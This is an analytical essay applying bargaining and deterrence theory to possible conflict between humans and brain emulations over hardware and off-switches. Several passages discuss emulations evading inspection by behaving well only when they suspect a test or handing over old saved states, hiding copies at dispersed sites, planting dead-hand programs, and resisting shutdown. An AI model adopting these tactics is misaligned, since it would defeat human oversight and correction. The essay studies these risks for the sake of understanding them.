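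Extending the example over many periods makes war more likely, because the concessions emulations can make before the shift are worth little compared with the long future after it. In Powell's version, the declining side makes the offers and both sides are very patient. War follows if the declining side's chance of winning is about to drop by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth, the drop must exceed 25 percentage points, for example from 0.8 to below 0.55. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes the demands, and a much smaller drop is enough if the sides are patient.

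Powell also attributes preemptive attacks to shifts in power, because a side that holds back gives the other the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift. If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, no deal will hold between patient sides when striking first rather than second raises humans' chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way, since the governments that went to war in 1914 had previously been at peace with the same weapons.

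### What would make emulations stronger

Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power over humans because companies will train them on more data and computing power, new abilities will sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems will help to improve their successors. These reasons only partly apply to emulations. A copied brain does not become cleverer when its owner buys more chips. In her talk on emulation, Salamon says that a brain is probably not designed for modular self-improvement, and compares it to "spaghetti code". She still expects emulations to try out biological changes and new kinds of education, and to copy any successful version onto all the available hardware.

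Emulations would mainly gain strength from numbers and speed. Training a human engineer takes more than twenty years, but a thousand copies of an emulated engineer could start work as soon as there were chips to run them. Salamon thinks that if emulation arrived late enough, there could quickly be billions of digital minds. The 2026 memo estimates that the world's AI chips could run 2,000 emulations, so running two billion would take a million times as much computing power. If computing power doubled every three years, reaching that level would take sixty years, or less if emulations turned out to need fewer chips.

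Emulations' speed would also multiply any head start they had. Salamon points out that emulations running a thousand times faster than people could do four thousand years of thinking during a four-year lead in an arms race. At the memo's five times human speed, they could do twenty years of thinking in the same period.

To see how soon such changes might matter, suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, a common simplification in models of conflict. Humans with a chance of 0.8 are then four times as strong as emulations. If human strength stayed the same, emulations would have to become about seven and a half times stronger to bring the humans' chance below 0.35. This would take about nine years if their strength doubled every three years, or about three months if it doubled every month, roughly the pace of Hanson's imagined economy. Moving every emulation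 to hardware that ran five times faster would immediately cut the humans' chance from 0.8 to 0.44, if speed mattered as much as the number of emulations.

Political scientists think a rapid shift in power is dangerous in itself. Goldstein quotes Jack Levy, who argues that leaders of a declining state treat a rapid shift as a sign of how far the other side will eventually pull ahead. A rapid shift also leaves them less time to build up their own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation.

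Humans would have some control over the pace of the shift, because emulations would need chips that humans make. Power could also shift towards humans, since AI systems that guarded data centres might make them stronger every year. Concessions would then more easily keep emulations from fighting, because a side that will probably lose gains little by fighting. In the two-period example, seizing control now is worth 1.6 times a side's chance of winning, so any side with a chance below 0.625 would prefer to take all of the first period's benefits. But receiving those benefits first wouldn't satisfy an emulation that expected humans to delete it afterwards.

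### When the shift is slow

Bargaining can sometimes keep the peace through a slow shift in power, because the rising side can concede a little extra to the declining side each year. According to Powell, war is certain if the rising side's strength grows by more in one period than the resources the sides save by not fighting.

Suppose the example repeats every year and humans value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so benefits of 1 a year forever are worth 10 in total. If humans have a 0.8 chance of winning and fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, seizing the hardware now is worth 6.4 to them. Each year, emulations offer humans just enough to prevent a seizure.

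| Fall in humans' chance of winning by next year | Share of this year's benefits that emulations must pay humans |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| 2 points | 78% |
| 4 points | 93% |
| 5 points | 100% |
| More than 5 points | No payment is large enough |

If the emulations' strength doubled every three years, the humans' chance of winning a war would fall by four percentage points in the first year, so the emulations could still offer enough concessions to keep the peace. If it doubled every two years, the chance would fall by six points, and the emulations could not offer enough to prevent a war.

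To avoid war, emulations doubling in strength every three years would have to pay the humans so much that they kept only about 8% of the first year's benefits, which might not cover their own running costs. If they needed a fifth of the benefits, they could keep the peace this way only if the humans' chance of winning a war fell by no more than about two percentage points a year. Such large payments would leave the emulations less to spend on new chips, which would slow their growth and reduce the need for further large payments.

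The calculation also assumes that humans foresee the decline and measure it correctly. A hidden copy, or a program that suddenly halved the number of chips each emulation needed, could make several years of change appear in one day.

### Bargaining over the off-switch

A deal can also shift power. Goldstein gives the example of territory such as the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Holding it gives a country a military advantage, and so a stronger position in the next dispute. He argues that an off-switch for AI would cause the same problem, because AI systems that agreed to one would be agreeing to become weaker. He thinks compromise over such things is unusually difficult. He makes a similar argument about whether AI systems should have a right to improve themselves, since even a limited right would shift power somewhat.

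Early emulations would bargain from the opposite position. Humans could already shut them down, and emulations would ask them to limit that power. Each limit would leave humans weaker when emulations asked for another. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to go away. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to make a believable promise may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

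However, Goldstein's argument is weaker if the sides can make small concessions. Fearon later showed, in work that Powell describes, that rational parties can bargain peacefully over something that affects their future strength if a small concession changes the balance only slightly. Each time, one side demands the most that the other will concede without fighting. The other side's position weakens slowly, but it still benefits from what it hasn't yet given up.

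War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, a ridge or a river in Powell's examples, shifts the balance of power sharply. If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, it again takes a shift of 25 points to make war certain when the side making the concession also makes the offers. A smaller shift can be enough when the other side makes them.

An off-switch can be limited in many small ways:

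- Operators could give notice before a shutdown, starting with ten minutes and later extending to an hour or a day.
- One official's order could be enough at first, with a judge's approval required later.
- Humans could give up the switch in one building at a time.
- The switch could pause emulations but not delete them.

The notice required before shutting down emulations' hardware would be easy to extend gradually. Ten minutes might be enough for emulations to save their states, and an hour would give them little more advantage in a fight. A month might give them time to move elsewhere, so the balance of power could shift suddenly at some point between an hour and a month. Negotiators would have to find that point without testing it.

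Exempting buildings one at a time would shift power gradually only if humans mainly wanted to keep an overall advantage. With ten buildings, exempting one might then reduce their chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.75. But if they feared that a single hostile emulation would copy itself wherever it could, one exempt building would be almost as bad as ten. Their chance of stopping it might fall from 0.8 to 0.4, a 40-point drop that is well beyond the 25-point jump. In that case Goldstein would be right that there is little room for compromise.

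A ban on deletion would shift power much less than his argument suggests. If an independent archive held a copy of every emulation but had no computers to run them, humans could still stop a dangerous emulation immediately, and the emulation would have much less to fear as long as it trusted humans to restart it. The archive would strengthen emulations in a fight only if somebody could get the copies out and find chips to run them on.

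The switch's effect on the balance of power could even be useful. Fearon observes that a rising side may want to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was often expected to let its rivals make matching gains. Emulations that wanted another 20,000 chips could offer to put them in a building where humans controlled the circuit breakers. This would let their numbers grow without raising their chance of winning a fight, though they would be more exposed to a human first strike.

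If the two sides could not divide control of the switch, they could in principle draw lots for it. Powell shows that both would be better off doing this than fighting, since the draw could give each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction. He concludes that the difficulty is making the loser accept the result. Humans who lost the draw, for example, would still have access to the circuit breakers and could cut the power.

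### Preventive wars between states

Wars between states provide some support for the theory, but it is hard to say how much. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common and more important than fear of an imminent attack. Reiter's count of only three preemptive wars fits the view that fear of an imminent attack is the less common motive. Fearon also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But that claim depends on how one interprets leaders' motives, which historians often disagree about.

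German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 partly because they feared that Russia was becoming too strong. Fearon explains that a deal would have been hard to reach because nobody could have made a stronger Russia keep a promise not to push too far in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. However, the German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon thinks that preventive fears made Germany more willing to gamble but did not cause the war by themselves. He also cites Levy's view that such fears are rarely enough on their own.

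Levy lists the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 among the sudden shifts that made war more likely. The railway let Russia send troops to the Far East more easily, and Japan attacked Russia that year. Fearon uses the same war to illustrate a different cause, namely that Japan knew its army was better than Russia believed but could not safely prove it. The explanations are compatible, but a list of wars can't show which one mattered more.

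Lindley found that the attackers in preemptive and preventive wars had, on average, less than half their victims' power. This is a problem for the two-period example, in which a side that weak should always accept a payment to stay at peace. Perhaps the victims refused to pay or didn't realise that an attack was coming. Or the attackers may have thought that no payment could make up for what they expected to lose, as an emulation facing deletion might.

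Some large shifts in power have been peaceful. The United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial power in the late nineteenth century, and Britain did not attack it. Goldstein mentions a theory that may help explain such cases. Under this theory, a rising power that is content with the existing order, for example because it profits from trade, has less reason to demand new terms. Emulations that earned a good living from human customers would have a similar reason for restraint.

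American leaders in the 1950s foresaw the shift in power that would come as the Soviet Union grew as a nuclear power. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country might then have a duty to start the war at the best moment, though it never did so.

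Powell uses the letter to show that war can be tempting even when the balance of power is steady. If two very patient sides together spend a larger share of their resources guarding against each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them will prefer to fight. Suppose humans and emulations each devoted 12% of the benefits of the hardware to guards, spare generators and network defences. Together they would lose 24% every year, more than the 20% that fighting destroys in the earlier examples. A spiral of defensive purchases could therefore give one side a reason to seize the hardware even if neither was gaining on the other.

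Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is closer to what a government might do to early emulations. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, near Baghdad, before it had begun to operate. Goldstein classes the strike as preventive because it was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, which would have shifted the balance of power. The attack also fits the conditions under which the bargaining model predicts one. The target was a single known site, the expected shift was large and sudden, and Israel could strike with little harm to itself. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back.

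Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and international inspectors uncovered a large hidden programme after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still argue over whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi weapon or encouraged Iraq to try harder. A government that seized the first few data centres running emulations might face the same uncertainty. It could take the chips in a day, but other laboratories would still have the brain scans and know how to run them, and any surviving emulations would have learned to hide.

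## What each side could know about the other's intentions

The bargaining examples assumed that humans and emulations agree on each side's chance of winning a fight. If they disagree, they can fight even when neither is gaining on the other. Suppose again that fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits of the hardware. Humans who put their own chance of winning at 80% will want at least 0.64 of the benefits, and emulations who put theirs at 50% will want at least 0.4. These shares total 1.04, so no division satisfies both sides. With that loss from fighting, a deal becomes impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

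Goldstein lists reasons to expect this kind of disagreement between humans and AI systems. Some apply fully to emulations, and others hardly at all.

### Judging each other's strength

Nobody has ever fought a war against emulations, so neither side could use past wars of this kind to predict how one would go. States usually have more evidence because, as Goldstein points out, they often fight over territory they have fought over before, with weapons that armies have used many times. A conflict with AI might instead be about control of information or large parts of the internet, and biological and chemical weapons might be useless in it. The same goes for a conflict with emulations, except that early emulations would run in a few large buildings, which governments know how to seize.

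Goldstein also thinks AI abilities are unusually hard to measure, because nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. An emulation's abilities would be easier to estimate from the track record of the person it was copied from. A government that knew what an engineer had achieved in twenty years could make a fair guess at what a hundred copies of her would achieve in a month. But it would be much less sure how many copies there were, how fast they ran and which AI tools they had.

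AI systems are hard to interpret, and they sometimes behave in surprising ways in unfamiliar surroundings. The inner workings of an emulation would also be hard to interpret. Hanson told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers could build an emulation by understanding only how each type of cell processes signals, without knowing why the whole thing works. But people predict one another's behavior without examining each other's brains, and they should be able to predict emulations the same way for as long as emulations keep their human motives.

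Goldstein also worries that humans and AI might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He suggests designing AI systems to analyse information the way humans do, which emulations would do from the start. But emulations would also make human mistakes, such as overrating their chances in a war. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states won only a third of the wars they started after 1945. If both sides overrate themselves, their estimates of their own chances of winning could easily add up to 125%.

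Some humans might be unusually overconfident. Goldstein expects many people to assume that an AI will always be a docile slave, and so to be certain of victory. People would find it harder to assume this about an emulation of a former colleague, but those who regarded emulations as recordings might still do so. Humans who put their chance of winning at 100% would demand 80% of the benefits, and emulations that put their own chance above 25% would refuse.

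Bluffing is at least as much of a problem with emulations as with AI. Weak emulations would have reason to look strong to deter an attack, and growing ones would have reason to look weak so that humans didn't attack early. Goldstein observes that bluffs work better when the other side is already unsure. Emulations would also have a lifetime's practice at lying to humans.

### Inspecting an emulation

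Even if humans could accurately estimate emulations' strength, they would not know how emulations intended to use it. Jervis thinks that if the Cold War was a security dilemma, much of it would have been avoided if each side had been able to read the other's motives or archives. An emulation's saved state could reveal its motives in the same way, if anyone can work out how to interpret it.

The easiest evidence to collect would be about the person the emulation came from. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues for a thorough selection of the first candidates, who should be volunteers and know the risks. Investigators could interview their friends and check their criminal records. But this evidence would show how someone behaved with one body and an ordinary job, and nobody's past shows what they would do after learning that the operator planned to delete them. If Schons is right that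 the first emulations will pool data from many brains, they will have no past to check.

Shulman suggests going further by staging situations and directly observing the emulation's software. Inspectors could start a copy in a simulated data centre, let it discover that a guard had left the control room unlocked, and see what it did. But if they also let the copy overhear plans for a shutdown, a peaceful emulation might lock the doors out of fear, and they would mistake it for a hostile one. To find emulations that want power for its own sake, they would have to give a copy that felt safe an easy chance to seize control.

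Inspectors would need to test an emulation in many simulated situations. If it would seize control in one situation out of a hundred, 300 varied tests would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. At the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour, 300 one-hour tests would cost $12 million. A cautious emulation that would otherwise seize control would behave well if it suspected a test. That would be good enough as long as it could never be sure that an opportunity was real, but a simulated world detailed enough to keep it unsure might cost far more than the emulation itself.

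Emulations would have good reasons to refuse. The inspectors would hold a complete copy, which emulations that feared mind-theft would most want to prevent, and the copy would know where all the backups were. Shulman describes a way around this for treaties between groups of copies. Each group contributes copies to a joint inspection team, which works inside a program whose code everyone can read. The team may send out only short, public messages, and its members regularly revert to an earlier saved state so they can't take home what they learned. The method requires inspectors whose memories can be reset, so humans would need emulations they trusted to inspect for them.

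Emulations could not inspect human minds in return. They would understand human fears from experience, and some would remember being afraid of emulations, which might keep them from assuming that everyone could see they were harmless. But these memories would not tell them the government's latest decisions. If only the emulations allowed inspection, they would reveal their plans and hiding places and learn nothing about the government's.

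An inspection that found no problems would also go out of date. Zanichelli and colleagues hold that a faithful emulation has to reproduce plasticity, the way a brain's structure and function change over time, so a copy that passed would keep changing as a person does. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience more than eighty years between monthly inspections. Shulman proposes to keep replacing copies with fresh ones. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that copies doing different jobs would learn different things that people might not know how to merge back into one mind, so replacement would throw away useful experience. He also doubts that a large mind's values can easily be separated from the rest of it, and thinks that detecting and removing differences in values might be expensive.

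Finally, the emulations might hand over the wrong copy. A group that had begun plotting in June could submit its saved states from May. Inspectors could prevent this by making the copies themselves, without warning, from the running machines. They would still have to copy most of the emulations. If one in a group of twenty were hostile, inspectors who picked five at random would miss it three times out of four. However many they copied, they would miss any emulation that was not on their list.

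### Reassurance that costs something

If emulations could not safely open their minds to inspection, they might prove their intentions through their actions. Announcing peaceful intentions would prove nothing, because hostile emulations would do the same. In Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), a party becomes believable by taking a risk that a hostile party would refuse. This works if trustworthy parties will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains why Kydd expects them to. Both kinds lose equally when someone takes advantage of them, but only a hostile party gives something up by not taking advantage of others.

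Suppose emulations run their own power station and humans have stopped selling them replacement chips. The two sides agree to try a partial exchange first, in which emulations give humans the circuit breakers for part of their power supply and humans send replacement chips for the same part of the machines. Each side has to act before it knows whether the other will. If both do as they agreed, they go on to a full exchange, and otherwise the talks end.

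The payoffs below are for the full exchange and come from Yoder and Haynes's version of Kydd's model. A trial with half the power supply counts half as much.

| Result for the emulations | Peaceful | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep the bargain | 2 | 1 |
| Emulations get the chips and keep the breakers | 1 | 2 |
| Neither side hands anything over | 0 | 0 |
| Emulations hand over the breakers and get no chips | −1 | −1 |

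Suppose the emulations think there is only a 20% chance that the humans are peaceful, and expect hostile humans to send nothing. If peaceful emulations hand over half their supply, they have a 20% chance of gaining 1 from the trial and 2 from the full exchange, and an 80% chance of losing 0.5, for an average gain of 0.2. If they refuse, they have a 20% chance of receiving chips worth 0.5 without sending any, after which the humans stop dealing with them, for an average gain of 0.1. Peaceful emulations therefore hand over half their supply, because the average gain is higher.

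Hostile emulations would refuse to hand over half their supply. Doing so would give them a 20% chance of gaining 0.5 from the trial and then 2 by cheating in the full exchange, and an 80% chance of losing 0.5, for an average gain of 0.1. Keeping the breakers and taking the chips now is worth 0.2. Humans who see emulations hand over half their supply can therefore conclude that those emulations are peaceful.

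The trial gives evidence of the emulations' intentions only if the right share of the hardware supply is at stake. Hostile emulations would hand over a tenth to appear peaceful, and even peaceful ones would refuse to hand over nine-tenths. At this level of trust, the informative range is 40% to about 67%.

But the payoffs assume that losing the breakers is no worse for an emulation than a bad deal is for a state. An emulation with no backup elsewhere might die. The next table triples the loss for emulations without a backup and shows the most that each kind of emulation would hand over if it expected the gesture to convince the humans.

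| Kind of emulation | Largest share of the power supply it would hand over |
|---|---|
| Peaceful, with a backup elsewhere | 67% |
| Hostile, with a backup elsewhere | 40% |
| Peaceful, with no backup | 18% |
| Hostile, with no backup | 15% |

If humans knew that none of the emulations had backups, a trial with between 15% and 18% of the supply would separate the peaceful from the hostile, though so narrow a range would be easy to miss. If they didn't know, they could trust only emulations that offered more than 40%, and peaceful ones without backups would never offer that much. A hostile emulation that had secretly copied itself abroad could risk offering more than a peaceful one that had obeyed the rules. Humans could reduce the problem by keeping a backup of every emulation somewhere that emulations trusted. All emulations would then be willing to risk more, but the limit would rise most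 for the peaceful ones.

The political scientist Evan Braden Montgomery argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) that a state that wants only security must often make itself more vulnerable to show that it does. He adds that an advantage for defence makes this no easier, because peaceful and aggressive states alike then buy defensive weapons, and a peaceful state has to make large concessions to distinguish itself. He finds that a state can reveal its motives safely only if defensive steps look different from offensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. Neither condition would hold for early emulations trying to secure their power supply. A private power station would look threatening to humans who rely on cutting the power, and attackers would have the advantage against a few minds in one building.

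Kydd argues that some gesture of the right size always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played the two-stage game for small sums of money. Each player knew whether their own payoffs were peaceful or hostile, but knew only the odds for their partner. As Kydd predicts, pairs of peaceful players ended up cooperating most often when the first stage had moderate stakes. Peaceful players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when those stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest, so cooperation was stronger evidence that a player was peaceful when the stakes were higher.

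In the laboratory, players cooperated much less than the model predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, pairs who were both peaceful failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes. Kydd holds that low initial trust need not matter, but in this experiment it did. The result may apply better to emulations than to the states it was meant for, since an emulated student would presumably play much as the student had. Emulations would also have more to fear, because they would be risking their power supply and the students risked only a dollar.

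A convincing gesture would also show only what emulations wanted at the time, and that might change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar problem among states competing over AI, in which a state about to gain a decisive advantage tries to show a rival that it won't abuse that advantage, so that the rival doesn't attack first. The paper examines four kinds of signal, including sunk costs, which the sender bears whatever happens, and tying hands, in which the sender arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word. Emulations whose power was growing could tie their hands by depositing ten years' earnings with a human bank, which would keep the money if they ever seized hardware. The deposit would reassure humans only while the bank could still keep it, and emulations that had won a war could take the money back.

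### Whether a build-up would give hostile emulations away

Humans might not need to know what emulations wanted if they could see preparations for an attack in time. Wong (2024), writing for Carboncopies, an organisation that supports emulation research, argues in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity* that they could. Wong says an emulation bent on destruction would use so much power and buy so much hardware that it would "light up like a beacon on the map". Wong makes an exception for emulations inside the few largest data centres, but says those centres are under constant watch.

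If an early emulation tried to set up on its own using 20,000 chips, it would draw 14 megawatts before cooling, and the chips would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The power company and the chip makers would notice a new customer of that size.

Chip activity would be much weaker evidence of an emulation in the big data centres, where nearly all early emulations would run. An emulation using 20,000 chips would take up a tenth of a 200,000-chip cluster, and a customer training an AI model might use as many. Twenty thousand chips are also only about 0.05% of the world's estimated stock at the end of 2026, so an emulation that rented them through an ordinary-looking company would resemble many other buyers. The operator could tell that the chips were busy, but would have to inspect the software to tell what they were doing.

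Emulations would also become harder to detect by their power use as hardware improved. If the hardware for one emulation became a thousand times cheaper over thirty years, and its power use fell by the same factor, it would draw about 14 kilowatts, as much as a few electric ovens. Wong gives no figures, so it isn't clear whether the claim about a beacon is meant to cover that period.

Humans could detect a build-up of hardware without knowing the reason for it. Peaceful emulations that wanted children, colleagues or spare capacity would buy the same chips as hostile ones. If humans took every purchase as a sign of hostility, better detection could speed up a spiral.

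Wong also argues that hostile emulations would lose interest, because hardly anyone could stay angry through hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time. But they wouldn't have to, because Shulman's method of saving a worker at peak alertness would also work for someone at peak fury, whom an accomplice could restart every morning. Fear doesn't need to last long either if, for example, an emulation believes humans will cut the power tonight.

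### A day that lasts for years

Goldstein expects the outcome of a war between humans and AI systems to be harder to predict because of their difference in speed, since AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds. Emulations running at human speed would not create this problem, but emulations running a thousand times faster would experience a government's day of deliberation as nearly three years.

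Waiting would be worst in a crisis. If a minister took ten minutes to answer a message, an emulation running a thousand times faster would wait a week for the reply. During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to transmit and translate, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. A delay of twelve hours would last 500 days for the fastest emulations. They would have that long to wonder whether the minister had decided not to reply or was asleep or looking for a lawyer.

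Perfectly rational emulations would not become more afraid while waiting for the humans' reply, because they would learn nothing unexpected from the delay. But groups are less steady. Ten frightened emulations could meet hundreds of times before the reply came, and a majority vote to attack at any one of those meetings would be enough to start a fight.

Goldstein notes that fast-moving opponents would force people to decide quickly, and that people make more mistakes when they hurry. A government that thought it had only minutes might let a program cut the power automatically, which would bring the risk of false alarms that Schelling described.

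Emulations could signal peaceful intentions by slowing down. Hanson expects them to change speed by changing hardware. Emulations that dropped from five times human speed to normal speed during the talks would free about four-fifths of their chips, and an operator could check that the chips were idle. This would be a costly signal in Kydd's sense, since hostile emulations would give up most of their head start. But Montgomery's objection applies here too, because peaceful emulations would have less time to save themselves if the humans were lying.

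Humans could instead send an emulation of their own to negotiate at the other emulations' speed. A trusted diplomat could settle in one human day misunderstandings that might otherwise last years. But at a thousand times human speed, she would experience that day as nearly three years among the emulations, with only a few short messages from home. When she reported back, her government's evidence of her loyalty would be nearly three years old by her clock.

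## Whether mutual vulnerability could keep the peace

The United States and the Soviet Union could not read each other's intentions either, yet they never fought a nuclear war. A common explanation is that each feared terrible retaliation if it attacked. If humans and emulations could each still do serious harm after being attacked by the other, the same fear might keep both from seizing the hardware.

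### How retaliation removes the gain from striking first

A side has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate after the other side's best attack. In the early 1950s the United States could not be sure that it had one. Its bombers stood on a limited number of airfields, and analysts at RAND warned that a surprise attack could destroy most of them on the ground. In a crisis, that gave both governments a reason to strike first, because the Soviet Union might have won by surprise and the United States might have lost its bombers by waiting. Missiles on submarines changed this from 1960, because no attacker could expect to find every submarine at once.

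The hardware game, in which a side should seize once it puts the chance of the other seizing above 40%, left out retaliation. If each side were certain to destroy whatever the other gained by seizing hardware, seizing would be worth nothing, whatever the other side did. Refraining would be worth 1 if the other side also refrained, and nothing if it didn't. So neither side could gain by seizing first, however likely it thought the other was to seize. Even retaliation that worked only half the time would halve the value of seizing and raise the threshold from 40% to 80%.

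Nuclear deterrence also depends on exposed populations, which is why some arms controllers worried about missile shields over cities. A state can hide its submarines and leave its cities exposed, but emulations could not easily separate their forces from their population. The minds that would retaliate and the minds that would suffer in a war would all be programs running on chips, so anything that hid some of them from a human attack could hide the rest.

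### What each side could do after an attack

Humans would have the more secure second strike, at least in the early years, because emulations that seized a data centre could not disarm the people outside. Emulations skilled at hacking could slow the human response by disrupting telephones, payments and electricity, though armies prepare to work without these.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews a debate about whether states would sabotage one another's AI projects. One objection in the review is that even a superintelligent AI, one that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important area, would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal, because governments can keep launch systems off outside networks and dozens of warheads might survive an attack. Early emulations would be far weaker than that AI, so they would probably struggle too. But nuclear warheads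 are little use against emulations running in a data centre in one's own suburbs, so humans would rely on cutting the power and retaking the building. That threat would deter only emulations that still ran at a known location.

Emulations would find it much harder to retaliate, because once the power goes off in the only building where they run, none of them can act. They could prepare by planting a program elsewhere, such as in a power company's computers, that would do damage unless an emulation sent it a message every hour. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a comparable system, often called Dead Hand, to get launch orders through even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

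A device like this has three drawbacks for emulations. A broken cable could set it off as easily as an attack could. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A program waiting for an hourly message would have nobody to make that judgment. The emulations would also have to tell humans about the program, since a secret threat deters nobody, and engineers would then start looking for it. Finally, most governments would treat planting it as an attack.

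If humans switched emulations off, they would immediately lose the emulations' work, a punishment that emulations would not need to prepare in advance. The loss would deter humans only if emulations did work that AI systems could not do for less. Humans could also avoid part of the loss by restarting saved copies of any emulations willing to keep working for them.

Human friends might be the emulations' most durable means of retaliation. A foreign government that earned money from emulations could impose trade sanctions on a country that deleted some, even if the emulations themselves had been shut down. But this would protect emulations only as long as that government thought their friendship was worth a dispute with another state.

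### Copies at many sites

Another solution, as with submarines, is to keep copies in so many places that no attack could reach them all. If each site independently had a 20% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one of ten sites survived would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Destroying every copy quickly gets harder as the number of sites grows. To have a 90% chance of doing so, humans would need a 99% chance of success at each of ten sites, or 99.5% at each of twenty. Few military planners could promise that, even against targets they had already found.

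But these figures hold only if the sites fail independently, and they might not. One flaw in the storage software could let an attacker erase every copy that depended on it. One company might own half the sites, or one court order might cover all of those in a country. The table shows what happens if there is a one-in-four chance that the attacker finds a weakness common to every site. If the attacker finds none, each site again has a 20% chance of surviving.

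| Number of sites | Chance that a copy survives if sites fail independently | Chance that a copy survives if there may be a common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 10 | 89% | 67% |
| 20 | 99% | 74% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 75% |

If the sites might share a weakness, no number of them would raise the chance of survival above 75%. Emulations would gain more by making the sites different from one another than by adding more. Ten sites with different owners, software and governments would be safer than a hundred that shared all three.

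Evidence is mixed on how often one attack reaches many machines. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The essay adds that machines of different makes under different operators would be hard to attack completely, partly because operators who noticed the attack could switch their machines off. This would protect an emulation's stored copies, but not a running one. However, Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could probably damage electronics across the continental United States. Delaney thinks a state would be least likely to choose that option, but emulations could guard against it only by keeping copies on other continents.

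A stored copy that survived an attack could retaliate only if it had a large cluster to run on. Suppose that twenty sites held the file but only two of them had a large enough cluster. If each site had an independent 20% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one copy survived would be 99%, but the chance that a cluster survived would be only 36%. The owners of clusters elsewhere might refuse to rent them to a fugitive.

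At the prices given earlier, storing a copy of an emulation at twenty sites would cost $1.2 million to $2 million a month, about as much as running one emulation for 30 to 50 hours. Running a copy at each site would cost $800,000 an hour. In the early years, emulations could therefore afford a very good chance of surviving but only a poor chance of fighting back.

Emulations might be less likely to strike first if their copies could survive an attack, even if they could not retaliate. In the hardware game, fear alone never gives a side a reason to seize if losing is worth more than 0.3 to it. Emulations with copies at twenty independent sites would meet that condition if they thought there was a one-in-three chance that somebody would eventually restart a surviving copy and let it live as well as before. They would be relying on human kindness, but they would have less reason to lock the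 doors the first time an engineer arrived unexpectedly.

Hidden copies would worry humans more than an enemy's submarines would, because a hidden emulation that got hold of enough chips could make a thousand copies of itself. Humans would therefore see dispersal as an escape attempt as well as a safeguard, which could start the spiral described earlier. Dispersal would also weaken humans' ability to deter an attack. If every emulation had a copy out of reach, shutting down a data centre would erase only its residents' most recent memories, and emulations could attack without much fear of retaliation.

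One way to imitate the nuclear arrangement would be for most emulations to live in known buildings, with no hidden copies, while a few lived somewhere secret with the hardware to retaliate. The known population would be exposed to attack, like cities, and the hidden group would be able to survive and strike back, like missile submarines. Humans would have to tolerate the hidden group. The other emulations would have to trust it to act for them and resist the temptation to hide copies of their own, which would take each of them no more than a few hours of running time a month.

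### Copies that do not fear deletion

The threat of retaliation deters only those who care what it would do to them. Shulman thinks many emulations might not mind being deleted, and that economic competition would favour those that didn't. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Shulman describes two ways in which someone could accept deletion. Some people agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is a psychological connection to some later person, whether or not that person is strictly oneself. An emulation with this view would see deletion with a recent backup as only the loss of some memories. Others might see deletion as death and accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could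 take up her projects and commitments.

Superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members accept being deleted for the group's benefit, would be more productive because they could delete tired or badly trained members and give the chips to better ones. If wages fell until they barely covered hardware rent, even a modest advantage would let these groups outbid emulations that wanted to stay alive. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to make up most of the emulated population in an unregulated market. He thinks regulation in one country might not last, because a rival that allowed superorganisms could gain a large lead in wealth and military power.

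Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. If the attackers are individuals who care about their own survival, each faces a 90% chance of death, so they should not attack. If they are copies in a superorganism, the loss is no worse to them than the deletions that happen in an ordinary week of work, and they can replace the lost copies on hardware built with the resources they capture.

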